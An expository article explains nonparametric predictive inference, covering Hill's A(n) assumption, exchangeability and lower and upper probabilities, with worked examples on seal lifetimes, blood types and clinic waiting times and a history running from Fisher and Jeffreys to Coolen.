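# Nonparametric predictive inference: interval forecasts from few assumptions

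## Forecasting the next observation and giving a probability as a range

Nonparametric predictive inference (NPI) is a statistical method for forecasting future observations from past ones. Unlike most statistical forecasts, it does not assume a distribution of a particular shape, such as the bell curve. It also does not use a prior distribution, which many methods need to represent what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. NPI makes one assumption, which the American statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968, about where the next value will fall among the old ones. When that assumption does not determine an event's exact probability, NPI gives a lower and an upper probability.

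Suppose a workshop has replaced the same pump seal five times. Sorted from shortest to longest, the seals lasted 140, 205, 230, 340 and 395 hours, and the manager wants to know the probability that the next one will last more than 300. Nobody in the workshop knows why the seals fail when they do, or has any reason to trust a formula for their lifetimes. Two of the five lasted more than 300 hours, so the probability is presumably near 0.4. But five seals is a small sample, and the count is also two out of five for thresholds of 240 and 330 hours, though 330 must be at least a little harder to reach.

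### Predicting a value and estimating a parameter

The manager wants to know whether the next seal will reach 300 hours. Much of textbook statistics instead estimates the average lifetime of all seals of this type. That average is a parameter, a fixed feature of the distribution that nobody observes directly. With records of a million seals, she would know the average almost exactly but still not know whether the next seal will last that long. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) defines NPI as predictive in the sense that its statements concern future observations rather than a parameter.

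Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, called the usual sharp distinction between estimating a parameter and predicting observations "largely illusory". In Bayesian statistics, at least, one calculation gives both answers, because a model and a prior together determine the probabilities of future observations given past ones. And in a finite batch, a parameter is only a summary of observations. If the factory made 200 seals, forecasting the lifetimes of the 195 still unused also gives an estimate of the batch's average lifetime. But prediction allows a method that doesn't use the parameter at all.

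A parametric forecaster picks a family of distributions, such as the normal, and fits it to the data. For the normal, this means choosing the curve whose centre and spread match the five lifetimes. The area under that curve beyond 300 hours is her forecast, a single number. A Bayesian would average over many curves in the family, weighted by the prior and the data, but would also end with one number. Either way, any information in the forecast about the stretch between 230 and 340 hours, where no seal failed, comes from the family.

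Assuming a family of distributions, such as the normal, is hard to defend. Hill repeats a remark that the mathematician Henri Poincaré heard from M. Lippmann: experimenters believe in the normal law of errors because they think it is a theorem, and mathematicians because they think it is an experimental fact. Hill thinks neither belief justifies the normal law and that conventional families suit only very limited contexts, though he presents this as his own point of view, not a finding. He explains that replacing the family with a prior over all possible distributions does not remove the problem. A distribution of unrestricted shape may have infinitely many parameters, so the prior can still strongly influence the forecast however large the sample is.

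### Exchangeability

NPI starts from something weaker than a family or a prior. Exchangeability is the judgement that the order in which observations arrive carries no information, so that every ordering is equally probable. Suppose three seals will have three different lifetimes, one short, one middling and one long. They can arrive in six orders:

- short, middling, long
- short, long, middling
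- middling, short, long
- middling, long, short
- long, short, middling
- long, middling, short

Exchangeability gives each of the six orders a probability of 1/6. The seal that arrives last is the longest-lived in two of them, so it has a probability of 1/3 of outlasting the others. It has the same probability of taking each of the other two ranks. The calculation does not use the lifetimes in hours. Durham University's *Nonparametric Predictive Inference* page gives the general rule that any one of n exchangeable quantities is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest.

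Exchangeability is easy to confuse with independence. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, defines two quantities as independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Suppose a mechanic takes three seals, one of them defective, out of a box one at a time. The defective seal is equally likely to come out first, second or third, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second seal has a probability of 1/3 of being defective before the first is checked, and a probability of 0 if the first turns out to be defective. Conversely, seals from two makers with different, known failure rates may fail independently, but they are not exchangeable, because it matters which maker's seal comes next.

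Hill describes exchangeability as a special form of dependence, and forecasting needs dependence. If the manager regarded the six lifetimes as strictly independent, she could learn nothing about the sixth from the five old ones. This is easy to miss in the textbook phrase "independent and identically distributed, with an unknown distribution". The values are independent only for someone who knows the distribution. Anyone who doesn't can use each value to learn about the distribution, and therefore about the next value. Hill notes that in Bayesian terms the phrase amounts to exchangeability.

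The judgement can be a bad one. Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, imagines 1,000 spins of a coin in which the first 416 land heads and the other 584 land tails. An analyst could hardly treat spin 1,001 as one more of the same kind. Similarly, if the workshop's seals lasted 395, 340, 230, 205 and 140 hours in that order, something in the pump is probably getting worse, and the sorted list doesn't show this.

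### Lower and upper probability

Exchangeability concerns the ranks of the lifetimes, not their lengths in hours, so many distributions remain possible for the next lifetime. Lower and upper probabilities are a general tool for such situations, and they are easiest to understand through an example without ranks.

Quaeghebeur gives an example in which eight people take a blood test that cannot tell type A from type B. Five results come back as "A or B", one as AB and two as O. If we use the observed frequencies as probabilities, AB gets 1/8 and O gets 2/8, while A and B share the remaining 5/8 in some unknown proportion. Each way of splitting the 5/8 gives a different probability distribution, and the set of all these distributions is called a credal set. Across this set, the probability of type A ranges from 0 to 5/8.

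The lower probability L(E) of an event E is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives to E, and the upper probability U(E) is the largest. The difference U(E) − L(E) is the imprecision. For "A or O", the lower probability is 2/8, when all five unclear results are B, and the upper probability is 7/8, when all five are A.

One rule ties the two together, and statisticians call it conjugacy:

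L(E) = 1 − U(not E)

The lower probability of an event E equals 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite, because the distribution that makes E least probable also makes its opposite most probable. For example, the opposite of "A or O" is "B or AB", whose probability ranges from 1/8 to 6/8, so the lower probability of "A or O" is 1 − 6/8 = 2/8. The lower probabilities of all events therefore determine all the upper ones.

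Lower probabilities do not add up in the way ordinary probabilities do. Type A has a lower probability of 0 and so does type B, yet "A or B" has a lower probability of 5/8. The distribution that brings A down to 0 is the very one that raises B to 5/8, so no single distribution reaches both minima at once. For events that cannot happen together the general rule is

L(E or F) ≥ L(E) + L(F)

with the inequality reversed for upper probabilities. Here the upper probabilities of A and B sum to 10/8, while that of "A or B" is 5/8.

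Coolen also requires that the bounds be no wider than needed to cover the set of distributions. Suppose A, B and O are the only possibilities, and the bounds are 1/8 to 3/8 for A and for B, and 1/8 to 7/8 for O. Together A and B have a probability between 2/8 and 6/8, so the probability of O must also lie between 2/8 and 6/8. The range of 1/8 to 7/8 for O is therefore too wide.

### Best bounds, or buying and selling prices

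Frank Coolen and Pauline Coolen-Schrijner, who wrote the Durham page, interpret lower and upper probabilities as the optimal bounds someone can deduce for a probability from the available information. On this reading, there may well be one correct probability, but the information is not enough to determine it. In the blood example, a more expensive test would have found three people of type A among the eight, giving a probability of 3/8, which lies between the bounds of 0 and 5/8.

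Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the field its usual name, interpreted lower and upper probabilities as prices for a ticket that pays one euro if E happens. The lower probability is the highest price at which a person is willing to buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she is willing to sell it. For "A or O" she buys at 0.25 or less, sells at 0.875 or more, and declines to trade in between. In the older theory of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian founder of subjective probability, the two prices coincide, and she must be willing to buy or sell at that price. Conjugacy follows because selling the ticket on E for 0.875 is the same deal as buying a ticket on "not E" for 0.125. Either way, she gains 0.875 if E fails and loses 0.125 if it happens.

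Walley's reading of lower and upper probabilities requires only that someone has attitudes to bets, not that a true probability exists. The arithmetic is the same as when they are read as bounds on a probability. Coolen mostly speaks of bounds, and uses betting prices when asking whether a bettor could exploit the stated numbers.

### Why 0.5 does not express ignorance

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. A coin of unknown bias that nobody has seen tossed is traditionally given a 0.5 probability of heads, since nothing favours either side, but 0.5 is also the right answer for a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents the difference by giving the tested coin the single value 0.5 and the unknown coin the whole range [0, 1]. Quaeghebeur similarly compares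 a coin that came up heads in half of 2 flips with one that did so in half of 2 million, where the usual estimate is 1/2 for both.

If probabilities are read as betting prices, someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 must be willing to buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads for 0.49 and to sell one for 0.51. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no reason to make either trade, and the interval [0, 1] does not commit her to either.

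An even split also depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose we know only that an ice crystal takes between one and two hours to fall a kilometre. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a probability of 1/2 that the fall takes under an hour and a half. The speed lies between 0.5 and 1 kilometre per hour, and the same event is a speed above two thirds of a kilometre per hour. Spreading probability evenly over the speed gives this event a probability of 2/3. The two answers differ even though both calculations are meant to represent ignorance. The set of all distributions gives the event the probability range [0, 1] under either description.

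Defenders of single numbers correctly point out that a Bayesian's model reflects how much evidence she has. If she has seen a hundred tosses, one more head barely changes her probability of heads, but if she has seen none, it changes a lot. Coolen's complaint is therefore about the number she reports, not everything she knows. To predict the next observation, she averages over any second layer of probabilities and reports one value. A person or program that receives only 0.5 cannot recover the evidence behind it.

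The difference seems to matter to people who bet. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red more probable. Many of the same people would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range of 0 to 2/3 for blue does if people dislike unknown odds. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead explain the pattern by saying that people habitually suspect whoever offers a bet of having an advantage. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and it is weak evidence about what people ought to do.

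A probability range of [0, 1] can never be wrong, but it is no help. NPI defines no probabilities when there are no data, and Coolen notes that the only answer consistent with it is then [0, 1] for every event that is neither certain nor impossible. The range can stay that wide even with data. If every observation so far belongs to a different category, the probability that the next one belongs to a category not yet seen still ranges from 0 to 1. The range usually narrows as observations accumulate, but width is not a perfect measure of evidence in general. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a coin's bias, there is more evidence than before, but the range may still be wide.

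### From Hill to Coolen

R. A. Fisher sketched the idea behind Hill's assumption in 1939, crediting "Student" (William Gosset), and Arthur Dempster stated it clearly in 1963. Harold Jeffreys had given the rule for two past observations, and according to *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025), Hill extended it to any number and introduced the notation A(n). Hill (1968), in *Posterior distribution of percentiles*, supplied the Bayesian derivation that Dempster had thought unavailable. Few statisticians adopted the assumption. The Durham page suggests this is because it gives probabilities only to the gaps between old values, so it is of little use to anyone who insists on a single probability for every event. Lower and upper probabilities solved this problem, and in the mid-1990s Coolen and his colleagues at Durham began to build methods that combined them with Hill's assumption, which they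 named NPI. Augustin and Coolen (2004), in *Nonparametric predictive inference and interval probability*, proved that the resulting bounds fit the general theory of interval probability. According to the survey in *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), NPI by then covered yes-or-no data, ordered and unordered categories, measurements and incomplete lifetimes, with uses in reliability and operations research. Loots and Coolen (2026) extend it to values known only to lie between two inspections.

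## Hill's assumption about the gaps between past values

The workshop's five seals lasted 140, 205, 230, 340 and 395 hours. These values divide the possible lifetimes into six gaps: under 140 hours, 140 to 205, 205 to 230, 230 to 340, 340 to 395, and over 395. Under Hill's assumption, the next seal has a 1/6 probability of failing in each gap.

The general assumption, A(n), applies to n past observations, sorted as x(1) < x(2) < … < x(n). Let x(0) and x(n+1) stand for the ends of the possible range, which are 0 and infinity for a lifetime. Coolen states A(n) in three parts:

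- The observations are exchangeable.
- Ties have probability 0, so no two values are equal.
- Given the n observed values, the next one falls between x(j−1) and x(j) with probability 1/(n+1), for every j from 1 to n+1.

Hill's 1968 version did not include the first part and so covered slightly more situations. Much of the third part follows from exchangeability, but one step is an assumption.

### What exchangeability gives before the data arrive

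Suppose the workshop is about to install two seals, one after the other. Under exchangeability, the shorter-lived seal is equally likely to come first or second, so the second seal outlasts the first with probability 1/2.

With three seals, the six orders listed earlier imply that the third lifetime falls below the first two, between them or above them with probability 1/3 each.

The n+1 different values can arrive in (n+1)! orders, where (n+1)! means (n+1) × n × … × 1. The last value is, say, the third smallest in n! of these orders, because the other n values can arrive in any order before it. The probability is therefore n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1), and it is the same for every other rank. The proof works for any shape of distribution, provided there are no ties.

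### The step from ranks to observed values

That proof gives a probability of 1/3, before any lifetimes are observed, that the third will fall between the first two. A(2) keeps this probability at 1/3 after the first two are known, which does not follow from the proof. For example, if the first two seals lasted 205 and 340 hours, A(2) gives a probability of 1/3 that the third will last between 205 and 340 hours.

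Suppose a chemist weighs a sample three times on a balance whose readings follow a normal curve around the true weight. She knows that the readings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 milligram, but knows nothing about the weight. Before she starts, the probability that the third reading will fall between the first two is 1/3. If the first two readings turn out to be 4 milligrams apart, they probably lie on either side of the true weight, and the probability that the third falls between them is about 0.90. If they are half a milligram apart, it is about 0.16. The probability averages 1/3 over all the pairs of readings that the balance might produce, but it is not 1/3 for either of these pairs.

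The chemist can correct the 1/3 only because she knows the spread of the readings. Otherwise she could not tell whether 4 milligrams was a large or small distance. The physicist Harold Jeffreys makes a similar point about the true value in the 1948 edition of *Theory of Probability*. He explains that the probability that the true value lies between two readings can be the same however far apart they are only if the readings are the sole evidence about the spread.

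Hill assumes that the observed values, whatever they are, contain no information about their ranks in the whole population. Under this assumption, seeing the values does not change the probabilities of the ranks, so the next value still has probability 1/(n+1) of falling in each gap.

### Judging the assumption after seeing the data

Hill specified A(n) directly as a set of probabilities for the next observation given the data, and Coolen calls it a post-data assumption. A Bayesian normally chooses a model and a prior before seeing the data, then calculates the rest. Coolen objects that this assumes she can foresee every pattern the data might show. He draws on Michael Goldstein's argument that logic does not oblige anyone who has seen the data to adopt the conditional probability she worked out beforehand. A user of NPI can look at the data before deciding whether the next observation is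 one more of the same kind.

Coolen's coin shows why the timing matters. It lands heads on the first 416 of 1,000 spins and tails on the other 584. That many heads is not suspicious in itself, since students who spun Dutch coins on edge found that the coins did not tend to land heads about half the time. Before the first spin, most people would probably have accepted that the spins were exchangeable. But exchangeability gives every arrangement of 416 heads among 1,000 spins the same probability, so anyone who keeps to it must make the same forecast for spin 1,001 whatever the order of the earlier results. Most people who saw this sequence would conclude that something changed after spin 416, drop the assumption and expect another tail.

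Coolen gives no rule for how odd the data must look before one drops the assumption, which is a weakness because anyone who searches 1,000 results for long enough will find some pattern. He also acknowledges that making an assumption after seeing the data does not fit the foundations of Bayesian statistics, which require such judgements in advance.

### Jeffreys, Fisher and the third value

Jeffreys at first took the step from ranks to observed values without noticing it. He was looking for a prior for the unknown standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. He assumed that, given two observed values, the third falls between them with probability 1/3, and he showed that only a prior proportional to 1/σ leads to this. Fisher (1933) attacked this reasoning in an article in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. According to *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, he held that such a probability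 describes frequencies over many repetitions and is not a degree of belief about the values at hand. Jeffreys replied in *Probability, statistics, and the theory of errors* (1933) that he and Fisher seemed to accept each other's mathematics, given the initial assumptions.

Aldrich (2005), in *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys*, dates the controversy to 1933–34 and describes *Theory of Probability* as the full Bayesian treatment of statistics that Jeffreys wrote afterward. In the 1948 edition, Jeffreys admitted that he had unconsciously derived his postulate from the probability of 1/3 that holds before the data are seen. He also showed that the probability of the third value falling between the two observed ones depends on the prior for σ. It is 1/2 with a prior proportional to 1/σ² and 0 with a uniform prior. For any fixed σ, the probability before the data are seen is still 1/3.

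By 1939 Fisher himself was proposing to keep the equal gap probabilities after seeing the data. He presented this as a fiducial argument, his term for deriving probabilities about unknown quantities from data without a prior. Lane (1980) notes more generally, in *Fisher, Jeffreys, and the Nature of Probability*, that Fisher's later views moved closer to ideas of Jeffreys that Fisher had rejected in the 1930s. Hill calls the fiducial argument intriguing but logically suspect, because it depends on being willing to keep the earlier probabilities once the observed numbers are known. In 1963 Dempster renamed the argument's results "direct probabilities" and applied them to future observations. Hill credits "Student", Fisher and Dempster with a sound intuition, but complains that none of them explained when it applies.

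Hill gave A(n) a Bayesian derivation in 1968, using samples from a finite population. Suppose two seals drawn at random from a batch of three last 205 and 340 hours. The remaining seal is the shortest-lived, the middle one or the longest-lived of the batch, and these cases were equally probable before the test. Hill chose a prior under which observing 205 and 340 hours is equally probable in all three cases. By Bayes' theorem the cases remain equally probable, so the third seal's lifetime has a probability of 1/3 of falling in each gap.

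Hill thought this prior described very vague knowledge well, but said that nobody can prove this or any other prior correct. For one or two past values, the standard normal model also leads to A(n) if the priors are vague enough. In 1968 nobody knew whether a conventional model could lead to A(n) for three or more, though Hill later constructed models that do. The dispute over the coherence of A(n) is partly about whether one set of beliefs can satisfy it for every n at once.

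### Ties

Real data often contain equal values, many of them because of rounding. Two seals that both lasted "205 hours" would differ if someone timed them in seconds. For ties, Coolen suggests assigning the probabilities to closed intervals, which include their endpoints. If the five lifetimes were 140, 205, 205, 340 and 395 hours, the interval between the two equal values would contain only 205, so all of its 1/6 probability would fall on that value.

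Other ties are real, and Hill's variant H(n) covers them. H(n) treats the population as a limited number of distinct values, each of which may belong to many members. Consider a large firm that pays its workers at ten different hourly rates, which an outsider does not know. She asks five workers, who earn 14, 17, 17, 21 and 26 euros. Hill's preferred prior makes every way of dividing the workforce among the ten rates equally probable. For this example it gives the following probabilities for the sixth worker's wage:

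| Sixth worker's wage | Probability |
|---|---|
| 17 euros, seen twice | 3/15 |
| 14 euros, seen once | 2/15 |
| 21 euros, seen once | 2/15 |
| 26 euros, seen once | 2/15 |
| A new rate, in any of the five gaps | 6/15 in total, 6/75 for each gap |

The gaps still have equal probabilities, but these now add up to only 0.4. If the number of distinct rates grows without limit and all the observed wages differ, the probability of a tie shrinks to 0 and each gap's probability approaches 1/(n+1), as in A(n).

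### Gaps of very different lengths

Suppose a sorted list of measurements has 26.00 next to 26.01 and 38 next to 47. Under A(n), the next value is equally likely to fall in either gap, although the second is 900 times as long. This looks absurd to anyone who expects a smooth distribution. They would attribute the closeness of 26.00 and 26.01 mostly to chance and think the next value far more likely to fall between 38 and 47.

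Hill replies that A(n) is exactly right for data on a "rubbery" scale, where only the order of the values means anything, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. A mineral that scratches another is harder, and the numbers on the scale record only this order. If a geologist has ranked ten rocks of different hardness, the eleventh is equally likely to take any of the eleven places. Exchangeability alone is enough here, because the geologist has only the ranking and no observed values that could change these probabilities.

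Hours are not rubbery in this sense, but dividing probability among the gaps in proportion to their length still gives results that depend on the scale. The seals' gap from 140 to 205 hours is about 1.2 times as long as the one from 340 to 395 hours, but about 2.5 times as long on a logarithmic scale. Using a length-based rule therefore requires a reason to prefer one scale, whereas A(n) gives the same probabilities on both.

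For ordinary measurements, Hill defends A(n) as an approximation. He imagines 100,000 adult emperor penguins, which normally weigh up to about 90 pounds, and supposes that we know every weight but one. The heaviest known penguin weighs 1,000 pounds, and the others we know weigh less than 100. Hill argues that the last penguin could be heavier still, because if one 1,000-pound penguin exists, there might well be another that weighs even more.

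A(n) is easy to accept in the penguin example, where it gives the missing penguin a probability of only 1 in 100,000 of being the heaviest. It is harder to accept for small samples. If the first man we measure is 210 centimetres tall, A(1) gives a probability of 1/2 that the next man is taller, which anyone who knows how tall men usually are would reject. Hill proved that if A(n) holds exactly for one sample size, it also holds for every smaller one, so accepting it as exact for the penguins means accepting A(1) as well. He explains the conflict by saying that A(n) need not hold exactly for the penguins, and that small errors at large n may build up as n decreases to 1.

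A(n) fails when we know something that links the values to their ranks. Hill gives several examples:

- If we believe that the population is roughly normal, some sets of ranks are more plausible than others.
- If we know that an observed value is the population's maximum, nothing can fall above it.
- If the values are whole numbers, nothing can fall between 26 and 27.
- If we know the penguins' average weight exactly, we can calculate the missing weight.

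The error from unequal gaps matters most for narrow events. With 99 past values, A(99) gives a probability of 1/100 that the next one falls between the adjacent past values 26.00 and 26.01, which is far too high for most measurements. An event such as "above 30" usually includes many gaps, some given too much probability and others too little, and these errors tend to offset each other.

### What A(n) leaves open

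A(n) gives each gap its probability "and goes no further", as Hill puts it. For the seals, the probability of 1/6 between 230 and 340 hours might all lie just above 230, all just below 340, or be spread in any other way.

The top gap also has no upper limit, so a seal that outlasts 395 hours might fail at 400 or at 4,000. The gap's probability of 1/6 would contribute about 67 hours to the expected lifetime if it all lay at 400 hours, and about 667 if it all lay at 4,000. A(5) therefore does not determine the expected lifetime of the next seal. A further assumption, that probability is spread evenly within each gap, would fix the distribution within the inner gaps, but it cannot apply above 395 hours because an even spread needs an upper limit.

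The manager's threshold of 300 hours lies inside the gap from 230 to 340, so A(5) does not determine the exact probability that the next seal will last longer than that.

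## From gap probabilities to lower and upper probabilities

The 1/6 probability between 230 and 340 hours could lie entirely below 300 hours or entirely above it. The two gaps above 340 hours count in full either way, so the probability that the next seal lasts more than 300 hours is at least 2/6 and at most 3/6.

The same reasoning works for any event B. NPI counts gaps in two ways and divides each count by n+1:

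L(B) = (number of gaps wholly inside B) / (n+1)

U(B) = (number of gaps that overlap B) / (n+1)

Coolen explains that the lower probability of an event B includes only the probability that must lie within B, while the upper probability includes all the probability that could lie there. The formulas satisfy the conjugacy rule, L(B) = 1 − U(not B), because any gap that is not wholly inside B must overlap "not B".

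### Nine waiting times

Suppose a walk-in clinic records the waiting times of nine patients, each on a different day. The times in minutes are 12, 15, 19, 22, 26, 31, 38, 47 and 65. They divide the possible waiting times into ten gaps, from "under 12" to "over 65". Under A(9), the next patient's wait has a probability of 0.1 of falling in each gap.

| The next wait lasts | Gaps wholly inside | Gaps partly inside | Lower and upper probability | Share of the nine past waits |
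|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 40 minutes | 47–65, over 65 | 38–47 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| between 20 and 35 | 22–26, 26–31 | 19–22, 31–38 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |
| more than 100 | none | over 65 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |
| between 12 and 65 | the eight from 12–15 to 47–65 | none | exactly 0.8 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |

No patient waited more than 100 minutes, but the upper probability of such a wait is still 0.1. The bounds are also 0 and 0.1 for a wait of more than 10,000 minutes, about a week, because the top gap has no upper limit. Anyone who knows the clinic's closing time has to add that knowledge separately.

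In the first three rows, the share of past waits lies within the bounds. Coolen says this always happens, so NPI is always consistent with the observed frequencies, though he admits that a range of 0 to 1 would also pass this test. The fourth row looks like an exception because both ends of the event are past values. Seven of the nine waits lie strictly between 12 and 65, and all nine are included if the ends count, but neither 7/9 nor 1 equals 0.8. Using closed gaps, as for ties, removes the conflict because the bounds become 0.6 to 0.8 without the ends and 0.8 to 1 with them.

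### Why the bounds cannot be narrower

Every distribution that satisfies A(9) puts probability 0.1 between 47 and 65 minutes and 0.1 above 65, so the probability of "more than 40" is at least 0.2. Each distribution also puts 0.1 between 38 and 47. If all of that lies below 40, the probability of "more than 40" is 0.2. If all of it lies above 40, the probability is 0.3, and splitting it gives any value in between. Any range narrower than 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore exclude a distribution that A(9) permits.

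Coolen traces this argument to de Finetti's "fundamental theorem of probability", which gives the range of values a further probability can take without contradicting those already stated. Walley's version, natural extension, uses prices. Suppose that for each gap, someone will buy or sell at 0.1 euros a ticket that pays one euro if the next observation falls in that gap. A ticket on "more than 40" always pays at least as much as the tickets on the top two gaps together, so she should be willing to buy it for 0.2. It never pays more than the tickets on the top three gaps together, so she should be willing to sell it for 0.3. Her prices for the gaps do not commit her to trading at any price between 0.2 and 0.3.

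Each bound is the best possible for its own event, but, as in the blood example, no single distribution can reach all the bounds at once. If we split "between 20 and 35" at 28 minutes, the lower probability is 0.1 for "20 to 28" and 0 for "28 to 35", but 0.2 for the whole interval. The extra 0.1 comes from the gap from 26 to 31, which lies inside the whole interval but not inside either part.

### Lower and upper distribution functions

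A distribution function gives, for every time t, the probability that the next wait lasts at most t minutes. NPI has two, one for the lower bound on this probability and one for the upper, and we can build both by increasing t from 0. At 10 minutes, no gap lies wholly below t, and t falls inside the gap under 12, so the bounds are 0 and 0.1. At 13 minutes, the gap under 12 lies wholly below t, and t falls inside the gap from 12 to 15, so the bounds are 0.1 and 0.2. Both bounds rise by 0.1 each time t passes an observed wait.

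| t lies between | Lower probability of "at most t" | Upper probability of "at most t" | Share of the nine waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 12 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 12 and 15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 15 and 19 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 19 and 22 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 22 and 26 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 26 and 31 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 31 and 38 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 38 and 47 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 47 and 65 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
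| 65 and infinity | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The lower and upper probabilities are equal at an observed wait. For example, a wait of at most 26 minutes covers exactly five gaps, so its probability is 0.5.

The table also gives bounds on the probability of waiting longer than t. At 40 minutes, the probability of waiting at most t is between 0.7 and 0.8, so the probability of waiting longer is between 0.2 and 0.3. Engineers usually work with the probability of exceeding t, which they call the survival function. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Age Replacement with a Renewal Argument*, use lower and upper survival functions to bound the cost of replacing a machine part at a given age.

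For an event with two ends, such as "between 20 and 35", the lower probability is the lower function's value at 35 minus the upper function's value at 20, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The upper probability is the upper function's value at 35 minus the lower function's value at 20, or 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If both ends lie in the same gap, as with "between 40 and 45", the first subtraction gives −0.1, so we set the lower probability to 0.

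### What determines the imprecision

The imprecision of an event is the number of gaps partly inside it, divided by n+1. Each endpoint that falls inside a gap adds 1/(n+1), except that two endpoints in the same gap count once. "More than 40" has one such endpoint and an imprecision of 0.1, while "between 20 and 35" has two and an imprecision of 0.2.

Coolen gives an example with the times of day of 21 traffic accidents. Times on a 24-hour clock form a circle, so the 21 times make 21 gaps, and he assigns each gap a probability of 1/21. For the next accident to happen between 6 pm and midnight, the lower probability is 5/21 and the upper probability is 7/21. For the two rush hours together, from 7 to 9 am and from 5 to 7 pm, the bounds are 6/21 and 10/21. The difference between the bounds doubles because the rush hours have four ends instead of two.

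The probabilities do not depend on the lengths of the gaps or the spread of the data. If the longest wait had been 650 minutes instead of 65, "more than 40" would still have a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. More observations reduce the imprecision. For an event with one endpoint, such as "more than 40", it falls to 0.01 with 99 observations.

The width of the range from 0.2 to 0.3 reflects only what A(9) leaves undetermined once we have the nine values. It doesn't account for how unusual those nine might be, so the range is not a margin of error around the true proportion of long waits. Suppose waits at the clinic are independent and exactly a quarter of them last more than 40 minutes. The range computed from nine waits contains 0.25 only if exactly two of the nine last that long, which happens in about 30% of samples.

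Walley proposed turning imprecision into a measure of information:

information = 1/imprecision − 1

This measure is 0 when the bounds are 0 and 1, and infinite when they coincide. For an event with one end that is not an observed value, the imprecision is 1/(n+1), so the measure equals n, the number of observations. For "more than 40" it is 9.

Coolen (1994), in *A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities*, reports that Walley derived the measure from some simple requirements. Coolen gives his own argument for it but adds that the relation between imprecision and information needs more research. In his invented example, three experts each give lower and upper probabilities that a machine part fails within a certain time. For failure within 12 months, one expert gives 0.22 to 0.42 and another gives 0.32 to 0.76, so the measure is 4 for the first and about 1.3 for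 the second. The first expert's answer is as imprecise as an NPI forecast from four past lifetimes, and the second's is nearly as imprecise as a forecast from one.

The measure depends on the event as well as the data, so it is a poor count of evidence. With the same nine waits, it is 9 for "more than 40", 4 for "between 20 and 35" and infinite for "between 12 and 65". After just one wait of 12 minutes, A(1) gives "more than 12" a probability of exactly 0.5, so the measure is again infinite. On Durham University's page about NPI, Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner relate the amount of information in the data directly to the imprecision. That works for comparing samples of different sizes on the same kind of event, but not for comparing different events.

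### Expected values need a known range

The clinic may also want to know the expected length of the next wait. As with the seals, the open-ended top gap means that it could be as large as we like. Alqifari (2017), in *Nonparametric predictive inference for future order statistics*, therefore assumes that all values lie between two known finite limits, a and b. The smallest expected value comes from putting each gap's probability at its left end, and the largest from putting it at its right end:

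lower expected value = (a + x(1) + … + x(n)) / (n+1)

upper expected value = (x(1) + … + x(n) + b) / (n+1)

Suppose the clinic sees everyone within two hours, so a = 0 and b = 120. The nine waits add up to 275 minutes. The lower expected value is 275/10 = 27.5 minutes, and the upper is (275 + 120)/10 = 39.5 minutes. The average of the nine waits, about 30.6 minutes, lies between them.

The difference between the two bounds is (b − a)/(n+1), which is 12 minutes here whatever the nine waits are. The choice of b therefore matters a lot in a small sample. If the longest possible wait were four hours, the upper expected value would be 51.5 minutes. The lower one would still be 27.5, because it uses the shortest possible wait, 0, instead of b. Alqifari shows that the same two bounds apply to the expected average of any number of future values.

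Knowing the range also lets us replace the lower and upper probabilities with a single value. *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* (2026) takes data between 0 and 1 and spreads each gap's probability evenly over the gap, which gives a single distribution function. Doing the same for waits between 0 and 120 minutes gives a probability of about 0.28 for "more than 40", 0.04 for "more than 100", and an expected wait of 33.5 minutes. If the longest possible wait is 240 minutes, the probability of "more than 100" doubles to 0.08, and the expected wait rises to 39.5 minutes. Both 0.04 and 0.08 lie between NPI's bounds of 0 and 0.1, and the difference between them comes from the assumed limit, not the nine waits.

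### Belief and plausibility

NPI's two formulas are a special case of an older idea. In 1967, Dempster, whose direct probabilities preceded A(n), studied how to use known probabilities for one question to answer a related one. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, explains Dempster's construction in general terms, and it fits the clinic well. We know that the next wait has a probability of 0.1 of taking each of the ten places in the sorted list, and we want to know how many minutes it will last. Each place corresponds to a whole gap of possible answers, not a single number, and Dempster called such a link a multivalued mapping. His lower probability for "more than 40" is the total probability of the places whose gaps lie wholly above 40, and his upper probability is the total for those whose gaps reach above 40.

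Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of belief functions starts from masses on sets. A mass of 0.1 on the gap from 38 to 47 supports that gap as a whole, without specifying how the support divides within it. The belief in an event is the total mass on sets inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. The belief in "more than 40" is 0.2 and the belief in "at most 40" is 0.7, while the remaining 0.1 supports neither. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which every mass sits on a single point.

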